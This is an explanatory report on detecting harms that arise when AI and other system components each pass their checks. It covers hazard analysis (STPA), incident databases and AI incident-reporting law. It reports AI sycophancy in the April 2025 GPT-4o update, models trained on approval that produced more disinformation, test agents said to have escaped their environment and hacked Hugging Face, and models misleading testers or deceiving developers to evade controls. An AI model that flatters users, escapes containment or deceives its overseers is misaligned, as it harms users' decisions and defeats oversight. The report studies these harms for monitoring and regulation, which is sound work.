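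M₂ can also miss a harm completely. If two groups of equal size each have an approval rate of 50%, and the rates change to 70% and 30%, the bank still approves half of all applicants. M₂ calculated on all decisions together then stays at exactly 1. The bank could calculate it for each group separately, but only if it had recorded each applicant's group. Like other forms of anomaly detection, M₂ also misses any unfairness already present in its baseline.

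De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues did not test any of this in production, and they do not claim that Santander uses it. They propose field trials comparing M₂ with simpler methods, including versions of the CUSUM, and say that the proposal should be revised if M₂ adds nothing.

### Experiments with groups of language models

The components in these simulations are simple formulas. Other researchers have run experiments with real language models, whose behaviour nobody wrote down in advance.

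In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) put language models in groups of three and had them predict people's incomes or credit risk from short profiles. The models debated each case, usually until they all agreed. The researchers then measured the gap in prediction accuracy between men and women. In one group, the three models had gaps of 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 when tested alone, but 0.133 or 0.136 when they debated, depending on the format. If a bank had set a limit of 0.12, each model would have passed on its own but the group would have failed. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members, as low as 0.077.

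Across the 20 groups tested, debate usually reduced this gap slightly, by a median of 3% for the income data and 8% for the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, it increased the gap by at least 38% for the income data and 45% for the credit data. Each percentage compares a group with one of its members, so an increase can be large just because that member started with a very small gap.

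The experiment has other weaknesses. The income test used only 488 profiles, so fewer than a dozen changed predictions could move the gap by two percentage points. The researchers also asked the debating models to give reasons but told the models tested alone not to, so some of the difference could come from the reasoning rather than the debate.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) examines how a group can acquire a bias. In its experiment, 24 copies of a language model played a naming game in random pairs. Each copy picked a letter, gained points if its partner had picked the same one and lost points otherwise, and had a record of its last five rounds. Nobody told the copies that they belonged to a larger group, but they soon all settled on one letter.

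When choosing between two letters, the copies showed no significant preference in their first round, but the population came to favour one letter when the researchers repeated the game. The bias appeared by the third round, once the copies had a history to react to. In one test, a copy that had failed to match twice chose the letter M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, it chose the other letter, Q, only 45% of the time.

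The individual model was therefore biased, but only in situations that arise after it has played with others. Testing one copy with an empty memory would not have revealed the bias. This suggests that testers could improve component testing by recording the situations that components reach when they run together, then testing each component in those situations. They would still need to test the whole system, because the number of possible histories grows quickly.

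### Optimising an incomplete score

The components of an optimising system may also change in a predictable direction. The theorem mentioned earlier, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, concerns a score that omits some of the things people value. The paper illustrates the problem with a content recommendation system whose total value is the sum of four things people care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents the limits on attention and screen space by capping the sum of the squares of these four quantities at 100.

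The company finds revenue easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so its score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. As it raises the score, it could pass through these states:

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
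| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the midpoint, the score and the total value rise together. A company that carefully studied the score at that stage would conclude that it was a good guide to what people want. After the midpoint, the score keeps rising while the total value falls, so anyone relying on the score would see only improvement.

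The system can end up better than it started. If the company adds diversity to the score, the three measured quantities finish at 5.8 each and the total rises from 16 to 17.3, although well-being still falls to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need three further conditions to guarantee a net loss. The optimiser must pursue the score to its limit, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. This second condition holds, for instance, in a simple model with suitably diminishing returns. The total value then eventually drops below any chosen level, provided that the floor on the omitted quantity is low enough.

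Real systems may not meet the conditions. A company may stop optimising early, or something it does not measure may improve along with the score. Where the conditions do hold, harm tends to move to whatever nobody measures, which complicates monitoring. If the company adds each newly discovered harm to the score, the system will shift the loss to something still missing from it.

Including the real goal in the score may not be enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the score rewards the real goal but also gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards it. Reaching the goal commits the system to a long unproductive period, so it earns a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step.

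A measurement becomes less useful as evidence when a system is rewarded for improving it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a company surveys its users about their sleep and rewards its recommendation system for good answers. The system might learn to show the survey mainly to people who are already well rested. The average answer would then improve even if nobody slept any better. A measurement of sleep that the system could not influence would remain informative, so the company has a reason to keep some measurements out of the reward.

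El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern in an experiment. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. They instructed the models to be truthful, but the training rewarded only the audience's choices. A separate model then checked the texts for several kinds of harm. In nine out of ten combinations of model and harm, the training made the harm more common. For example, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the exception, the same share for the other model fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, so they would be easy to miss in a sample of individual texts.

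Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that people can avoid the loss in their model by revising the score regularly. At each review, people choose the quantities that matter most at that moment and stop or redirect the optimiser before its changes do net harm. This works only if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the interval between reviews. A company that updates its ranking rules every day but surveys its users once a year would be far from meeting the second condition.

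### Eight weak chemicals

Toxicology provides a good laboratory precedent for the accumulation of small effects. Regulators have traditionally tested chemicals one at a time and looked for a dose with no observable effect. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested combinations of such doses. They used eight chemicals that weakly mimic the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A and several parabens, and measured the response in genetically modified yeast.

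Researchers estimated the concentration at which each of eight chemicals would produce 1% of the maximum effect. Kortenkamp explains in *Endocrine Disruption* that they then mixed all eight, each at half its estimated concentration. Each chemical's effect alone was too small to measure, but the mixture had a clear effect, close to the size predicted from the individual dose–response curves.

The prediction treats chemicals that act on the same target as different dilutions of a single substance, so eight half-doses amount to four full doses. If a full dose produces a 1% effect and the effect grows with the square of the dose, which is plausible for low doses of some chemicals, each half-dose alone would produce an effect of 0.25%. The eight separate effects add up to only 2%, but four full doses would produce about 16 times the effect of one, or roughly 16%. Adding up the individual effects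 would therefore badly underestimate the result, even with perfect measurements and no special reaction between the chemicals.

Because measurements are imperfect, a dose with "no observed effect" may still have an effect. Kortenkamp cites a cell test of one form of the pesticide DDT, in which the highest dose with no statistically significant effect corresponded to an estimated 9% of the maximum response. Small effects can also combine when chemicals act independently. If 100 chemicals each had a 1% effect, their joint effect would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

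Yeast has none of the feedback controls of a whole animal, so Kortenkamp cautions that researchers have to repeat the experiments in each new setting. Some have done so. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish* describes a mixture that produced a response of more than 50% in live fish, although each ingredient had no effect by itself at the concentration used. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, tested mixtures of up to 17 chemicals on human cells. They note growing evidence that the same prediction method works well in laboratory tests, though some studies have found small deviations.

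The effects of digital products could add up in the same way if several products affect the same thing, such as sleep. Each company might run an honest trial, find no significant effect and launch its product. But nobody has established dose–response curves for apps as toxicologists have for these chemicals, so we can't predict the total effect in a comparable way.

### Possibility and frequency

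Proofs and experiments of this kind can show that a harm is possible and how it arises. That is enough to refute the claim that a system is safe if every component passes its checks. Investigators can also use the explanation to decide what to measure, such as approval rates by group or combined exposure to several products.

Proofs, simulations and laboratory demonstrations cannot establish how often the harm occurs, because researchers choose the settings, often to make an effect visible. Madigan and colleagues selected their own 20 groups of models, so the share of those groups that became more biased is weak evidence of the share of banks with the same problem. Estimating that would require examining real systems chosen without regard to whether they had gone wrong. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose field trials in financial institutions, and point out that an institution testing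 its own safeguards has an incentive to find that they work. They recommend that such an institution publish its hypotheses in advance, give regulators the raw records, and let outside academics publish the results whatever they are.

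## Hazard analysis: deciding in advance what to monitor

Researchers designed each of those simulations and experiments with a particular harm in mind, such as unequal approval rates. An organisation launching a new system has to work out for itself which harms are possible and what to measure to detect them. Safety engineers call this *hazard analysis*. Most older methods start from broken parts. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, also covers parts that work as designed but interact badly.

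### The four steps of STPA

Google has used STPA on its software since 2020. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes how Google engineers applied it to the part of Google Maps that marks roads as closed.

Analysts first list the *losses* they want to prevent and the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. The road-closure team listed loss of users' trust, failure of the product's mission and bad publicity as losses. The hazard was a map that no longer matched an outside provider's list of closures.

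The analysts then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands running down and feedback running up. A controller can be a program, a person or a department. In the planned design, a program compared the provider's latest list with the previous one and sent the map only the differences. If 25th Street was new on the list, the program sent a command to close it on the map. The program received no feedback about which closures the map was showing, because the designers assumed the map matched the last list.

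In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that is harmful in the circumstances.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or carries on too long.

The unsafe action here was of the first kind, because the program might not send "close" for a street that was on the list but missing from the map.

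Finally, the analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The controller might decide badly despite good feedback, or the feedback might be wrong or missing. A command might also never arrive or have no effect. In one scenario, the command to close 25th Street has no effect. The next list still includes 25th Street, so the program finds no difference between the two lists and sends nothing. The map keeps showing the closed street as open.

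The engineers conclude in their slides that "No component failed." The lost command could be called a brief fault, but the error persists because the program keeps doing exactly what its designers intended. The team found the problem in a design document and added the missing feedback from the map. Klein and colleagues put the work at 26 engineer-hours, compared with months if the problem had been found after launch. The second figure can only be an estimate, since the incident never happened.

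### Why older methods miss these hazards

In *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the consequences. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods treat accidents as the result of failures, so they leave out any component that does its job.

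Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, unless the sensors indicated that it was on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid instead of spinning normally, so the software kept the reversers off and the plane ran off the end. A fault tree might have included a jammed reverser or a software crash, but neither occurred. An analyst using STPA would have asked when blocking the reversers is unsafe, and one obvious answer is after the plane has landed. Experienced engineers could add such a case to a fault tree, but the method doesn't prompt them to.

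Engineers also use fault trees to calculate the probability of an accident, and often dismiss hazards that seem too unlikely. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. The predicted rate was one malfunction in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, which is nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

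According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts comparing the methods always found more scenarios with STPA, including all those found with the older methods. In some tests, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. These blind tests are better evidence than the number of scenarios found, but the summary comes from STPA's own developers.

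### Assumptions as early warnings

Once analysts know how a loss could happen, engineers can design controls to prevent it. Those controls work only while certain assumptions hold, so Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions. Her *leading indicators* are warning signs that a safety-related assumption has failed or is becoming dangerously weak.

Her main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that for two decades there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Many of the device's calculations depend on this figure, so somebody has to keep checking it. The designers also assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey TCAS if an air traffic controller contradicted it, and that the controller would have a colleague on duty. By the time two aircraft collided over Überlingen,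 Germany, in 2002, one of the airlines had long been training its pilots differently, and the control centre had for some time been leaving a single controller on duty at night. Checking either assumption would have required no new technology.

For each indicator, Leveson wants an organisation to write down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. People tend to explain away unwelcome news, so she wants them to agree on the response in advance. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, an audit identified most of the practices that led directly to it, but the company never made sure that anybody corrected them. When staff turned off the unit that refrigerated the dangerous chemical, the plant also raised the threshold of its temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give early warning.

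Some responses, such as a training programme, are *shaping actions*, which help to keep an assumption true. Others are *hedging actions*, which prepare in case it fails. Leveson also recommends *signposts*, which are foreseeable changes that trigger a new analysis, such as the arrival of a new type of aircraft.

To choose which assumptions to monitor, she asks whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating a probability. This guards against the kind of mistake made with the 787 batteries, but it produces a longer list.

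### The case against industry-wide indicators

Many companies instead monitor a few general signs of danger, such as overdue maintenance, small leaks or staff survey results. Leveson argues that decades of work on such indicators, especially in the petrochemical industry, have achieved little, perhaps because no single set suits every plant. Two refineries with different designs rely on different assumptions. General indicators can also measure the wrong kind of safety, since a company with few slips and falls may still be close to an explosion.

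Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Just before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month on the shuttle programme, and none of them helped to predict the accident. Telling staff to be alert to weak signals does not solve it either. Leveson (2013) points out in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* that most weak signals do not precede an accident, and that people can pick out the important ones only if they know what to look for.

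Her argument is weaker against general measures of harm that has already happened. The English hospital charts apply a single measure, deaths, to many very different organisations, and they helped expose the failings at Stafford, but only after patients had died. For earlier warning, a hospital would have to monitor whatever its own patients' safety depended on.

Some evidence suggests that deriving indicators from a specific system identifies new ones. Dokas and colleagues extended STPA to identify warning signs and tried the method at a drinking-water plant. According to Leveson, they found 43 signs, only six of which the staff already used, and the plant adopted 14 of them. The staff evidently thought these were worth using, but their adoption does not show that they prevented any contamination.

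### A worked example: an assistant trained on approval

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that people consult about personal decisions. Users can rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. Every week a training program adjusts the assistant to increase approval, and testers check the new version for factual errors and forbidden content. Approval keeps rising, and every version passes the testers' checks.

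The loss to prevent is that users make worse decisions than they would have without the assistant. The hazard is that the assistant tends to endorse mistaken plans. The worst conditions would be that the user is about to act and has nobody else to ask.

In the control structure, managers set a target for the training program, the program trains the assistant, and the assistant advises users. Ratings return to the program within seconds, but no information comes back about how the users' decisions turned out. The Google Maps team found the same sort of gap.

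The program's main command is to reward an answer, which makes similar answers more common. It could be unsafe in all four ways:

| Problem with the command | In this system |
|---|---|
| Missing | The program does not reward an unwelcome warning that would have helped the user |
| Harmful | It rewards an answer that agrees with a mistaken user |
| Badly timed | It rewards the answer before anyone knows how the decision turned out |
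| Continued too long | It keeps raising approval after approval and benefit have parted |

A loss scenario might begin with a woman who tells a chatbot that she plans to put all her savings into her brother's restaurant. The chatbot could warn her about the risk or praise her generosity. Users give more thumbs up to praise, so training on their ratings makes such answers more common. She invests, the restaurant closes a year later, and she blames the economy. Every component has met its specification. The scenario is realistic enough, since in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

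The company's central assumption is that approval tracks benefit. It could set out that assumption and three others like this:

| Assumption | Measurement | When | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tracks benefit | Share of users who regret their decision three months later, by the rating they gave | Monthly | Stop training on ratings if the gap between the two groups halves |
| The assistant points out flaws in plans | Share of 1,000 fixed test plans whose flaw it mentions | Before each release | Withhold the release if the share is three points below the launch version's |
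| People who rate answers are typical users | Regret among randomly chosen users who never rate | Quarterly | Adjust the ratings or stop using them |
| Users seek other advice before big decisions | Share who say they consulted someone else | Quarterly | Have the assistant recommend a second opinion |

To illustrate the first row with invented figures, suppose that at launch 30% of users who disliked the advice later regret their decision, compared with 15% of those who liked it, a gap of 15 percentage points. With a thousand people in each group, random variation would typically change the gap by about two points, so a fall to 7.5 points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

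The company should also track the overall level of regret. If regret rose to 40% and 25%, the gap would still be 15 points, even though many more people were making bad decisions. A recession could also raise that level, so to establish the cause the company would need a comparison group, such as randomly chosen users whose assistant was not trained on ratings. Regret is also only another proxy. The woman with the restaurant might regret nothing, and someone whose judgement has deteriorated may be slow to recognise a mistake.

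The test plans can give an earlier warning because the company can run them before anyone acts on the advice. Testers would have to keep the plans out of the training data and compare each version with the launch version to catch a slow decline. Somebody also has to decide which plans are flawed, and sensible people will disagree about how much a person should risk to help a brother.

The company could add signposts as well. For example, it might repeat the whole analysis before offering the assistant to teenagers.

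### Applications at Google and in a Dutch city

The best-documented results in software come from Google and mainly concern outages. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021, incorrect data about a critical service led the program to calculate a quota far below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before applying the cut so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a significant outage.

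The incorrect data were a fault, so this harm did not arise purely from components operating within specification. But the system was in a hazardous state for weeks before users were affected, and a monitor for that state could have caught it. Engineers had focused more on how the program calculated quotas than on the data it received. Google reports that teams new to STPA often find missing or inadequate feedback, although its trainers found it hard to teach people to draw useful control structures in a two-day workshop.

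Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites Google's 2021 account of its pilot. Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects, and Google judged that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be a large benefit for the effort, but Google was judging its own pilot in hindsight. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that later analyses each took some weeks of engineering time and together uncovered hundreds of scenarios. They do not estimate how many of these would have led to an outage.

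A Dutch study, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with social harm. It examined Avola, a program that helps a city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits by applying rules that legal experts have checked against the law. The eight participants came from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. Six of them annotated maps of the system, which the researchers used to carry out an STPA.

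In one scenario, Avola gives a wrong recommendation because a citizen's records are out of date. The caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", and the citizen loses benefits. If the citizen complains, the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible. The researchers found no sign that anybody combined complaints to look for a pattern, and the city's impact assessment stated that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city could therefore resolve every complaint correctly and still miss a systematic error. Counting complaints by cause would be a simple indicator of such errors.

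The researchers did not establish that Avola had wrongly denied anyone benefits. They did not involve claimants directly, relying on the ombudsman's staff and civil society groups to represent citizens' interests. The ombudsman's staff contributed least to the maps. They were more interested in what happened to people than in how the system worked. One of them remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

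### Chains of components from different companies

Analysts can draw a control structure only if they know what the components are. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that identifying them is increasingly difficult for AI products, which often combine models, databases and filters from several companies. They use the term *cascade* for the way effects build up as components pass data to one another, and call on evaluators to trace these cascades.

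In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the system files a formal report. Each step may be reasonable given the one before, but together they turn a passing remark into a high-priority case.

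An evaluator who tested only the language model might find that it handles crises well, while one who tested the finished chatbot might notice the overreaction but not where it began. Neumann and Singh therefore want methods for recording how data change at each handover, and mention systems theory as one promising source. STPA could help evaluators choose which handovers to record. But each company usually sees only the components it manages, so companies would have to share information to draw the full diagram. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not measure how often cascades cause harm.

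### Losses that nobody lists and harms that nobody counts

An analyst can trace only the losses that somebody has named. The losses listed for Google Maps all concerned the company and its product, so an analyst starting from that list could overlook residents of quiet streets onto which the app diverts traffic, as critics say Waze has done. Inviting outsiders to help, as de Troya and colleagues did, makes such omissions less likely.

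STPA also gives no rates. Mylius defends qualitative judgement where data are scarce and the potential harm is severe, but such judgement works less well for small harms spread across many people. Leveson recommends ranking indicators by the severity of the hazard. Five minutes of lost sleep would rank near the bottom of that list, although it would matter a lot if it happened to ten million people every night. To rank it properly, the company would need to know how many people lost sleep and how much they lost, and hazard analysis cannot supply those figures.

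Direct evidence that the approach prevents harm is limited even in engineering. Leveson documented the assumptions behind TCAS, but she calls that experience anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluation. None of the applications described here measured whether a population ended up better off. Harel (2026) also objects that STPA still relies on designers to foresee most hazardous scenarios, which becomes harder as systems grow more complex. It is harder still with optimising systems, because they keep changing after the analysis. The company with the assistant could list every unsafe reward it could think of. The training program might still find another way to win approval, and the company might learn of the problem only from the people harmed.

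## Incident reports and case studies

Hazard analysis never covers every harm, so a company may first learn of one from the people injured, or from doctors, journalists or its own staff. Most laws on monitoring AI depend on such reports. But people can report a harm only if they notice it and suspect its cause, and both are difficult when every part of the system seems to be working.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

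On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company's checks failed to prevent the release.

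OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers, then improves it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and their weights shape the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

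Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal takes three points off a flattering answer, and each of two changes adds two points. With either change alone, flattery still loses a point, so testing that change reveals no problem. With both, flattery gains a point and training starts to favour it.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the combined model through sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. They seemed to like it. But the training had rewarded the model for users' approval, and the A/B test measured largely the same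 thing, so it was a poor check on whether approval had become misleading. (A small test can also lack the statistical power to detect a rare harm.)

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

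OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, adds that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

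### Was the update a fault?

The update looks a lot like a within-specification harm. Engineers had tested the changes separately, the combined model did well on the launch checks, and the result was still bad. Whether it counts as one depends on the standard, a difficulty that Mars Polar Lander also raised. The new version had no fault by the tests OpenAI ran, but it was at fault under the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, though nobody had turned that rule into a test.

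The evidence that the combination of changes caused the harm is also incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up signal might have caused most of the harm by itself.

The case is a poor example of a harm that nobody can see in a single record, because users could recognise the flattery in one conversation and compare it with the version they had used the week before. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the same shift had arrived in five small steps, users would have seen a much smaller difference between one version and the next. OpenAI did not say how many people acted on bad advice, and estimating that number would require usage records.

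A few testers' unease and then users' reactions revealed the problem, and neither came from a planned measurement of sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over a behavioural problem even if the A/B results look good. The new test will help with sycophancy, but the second promise matters more for unforeseen problems because it gives testers' impressions some weight in launch decisions.

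### What incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected reports of harm from AI since November 2020. It takes submissions from the public and specialists and relies heavily on journalism. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 entries, each describing an incident in which one or more people suffered harm or narrowly escaped it. Hoffmann (2025) drew on more than 200 of these entries in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* to work out how AI causes harm. Hoffmann counted a case as AI harm only if there was a direct link between what the system did and the injury.

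One of Hoffmann's six categories, *integration harm*, is close to within-specification harm. It covers systems that work as intended but cause harm where they are installed. Starbucks, for example, used software to match staffing to expected customer numbers. The software saved money, but workers' shifts changed constantly at short notice, and they could not predict their income.

Another example is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that the Chicago police began using in 2016 to detect gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to arrest the offender. Callers who waited longer would have had no reason to blame the microphones. A 2024 statistical study covering six years found the effect, and somebody later entered the study in the database as an incident. Databases can therefore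 store evidence of aggregate effects, but other methods have to produce it first.

Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents and found that 89 (45%) involved AI failures, such as errors, malfunctions and biased output. This percentage doesn't measure the share of all AI harm caused by failures, because journalists prefer to report striking stories. Hoffmann suspects that the database underrepresents integration harm for this reason. She adds that some harms rarely appear as separate incidents, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education.

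MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a similar limit. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the database and rate each incident for 13 types of harm, on a five-point scale from negligible to catastrophic. Because the scale rates incidents one by one, it "does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as the displacement of workers. Adding up the scores would not help, because many small harms are never reported. If ten million people each lose five minutes' sleep to an app, nobody files a report, so there are no scores to add.

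Sometimes an organisation has all the individual cases but nobody looks at the total. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that the testing company ETS used to catch people sitting English tests on behalf of visa applicants in Britain. Over three years, it flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas as a result. The software was almost certainly faulty, so this was not a within-specification harm. Still, reviewers working through one recording at a time were badly placed to notice the problem, while anyone who calculated the percentage flagged would have had good reason to stop.

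### What the law counts as an incident

Companies can choose whether to contribute to a public database, but several new laws oblige them to report certain incidents to the government. California's law, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. There are four kinds:

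- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

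The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, which limits the use of the second kind for detecting slow harms, even though it sounds the most promising for them. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, must arise from "a single incident" in which the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An assistant that slightly worsened the judgement of a hundred million people would meet none of these conditions, however large the total loss.

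New York will apply the same test from 1 January 2027, when the final version of its RAISE Act takes effect (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act copies California's definition, including the words "single incident", but gives companies only 72 hours to report (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois uses an identical definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

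Arnold and Llerena argue that these laws may not cover even dramatic events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was arguably not reportable in any of the three states, because nobody had died or been injured, and it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or shown that a catastrophe was more likely. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are meant to supply this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require a report only once the information is known.

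European law is broader. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including death, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how officials would interpret this requirement.

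Some of the draft guidance favours fault detection. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider has stated. A ranking rule that works exactly as documented seems to fit neither description. But the draft's examples include a credit-scoring system that shuts out people from certain neighbourhoods, which could happen without the software breaking down. Regulators could probably demand a report on a lending system like the one in the earlier counterexample, if its effects were large and broke anti-discrimination law.

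The test of causation also makes harm to health hard to report. Under the draft, an incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or at least probably would not have. Suppose an assistant with ten million users raises the share who develop serious depression from 5% to 5.1%. That makes 510,000 cases, of which the assistant caused 10,000. Each case is serious enough to report, but the chance that the assistant caused any particular one is only about 2%. An official who applied the test case by case would find nothing to report, although applying it to the whole group would reveal 10,000 injuries.

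The draft also covers "widespread infringements", which harm collective interests such as public health in several countries. This is the closest the Act comes to describing an aggregate effect. But an infringement must both break EU law and qualify as a serious incident, so a lawful product that did slow damage would not be covered. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a definition that suits such harms better because it includes a "series of events" involving "one or more AI systems", which could cover both accumulation and interaction. The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD where possible.

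Observers have had little chance to see how regulators will apply all this. The EU has postponed its rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply. Signatories must look for incidents in news stories, research papers, incident databases and their own records, and must give users a way to report problems. Including research papers is sensible because a population study could lead to a report even if no user had complained. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI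 Act* lists serious harm to mental health among the reportable outcomes and notes that companies may group similar incidents. However, grouping does not help with harms too small to report individually.

### Proposals for wider reporting

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a memo they wrote in October 2026 in response to New York's law. They object that the law uses the computing power spent on training to decide which models it covers, which is a poor guide to the danger AI agents pose. In June 2026, for example, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can operate.

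The memo also calls for reports from every company in the chain that delivers an AI product. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't see what happens to it afterward, but the businesses that build on the model may. Reports from the whole chain would help with harms that arise when components from different companies interact. The memo warns that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable way yet to prevent this.

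Matias and Zhang argue that one company's AI incident reports are hard to compare with another's because no standards exist for describing incidents. They also argue that the law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, so they call for infrastructure that makes reporting easier and for strong rules on conflicts of interest.

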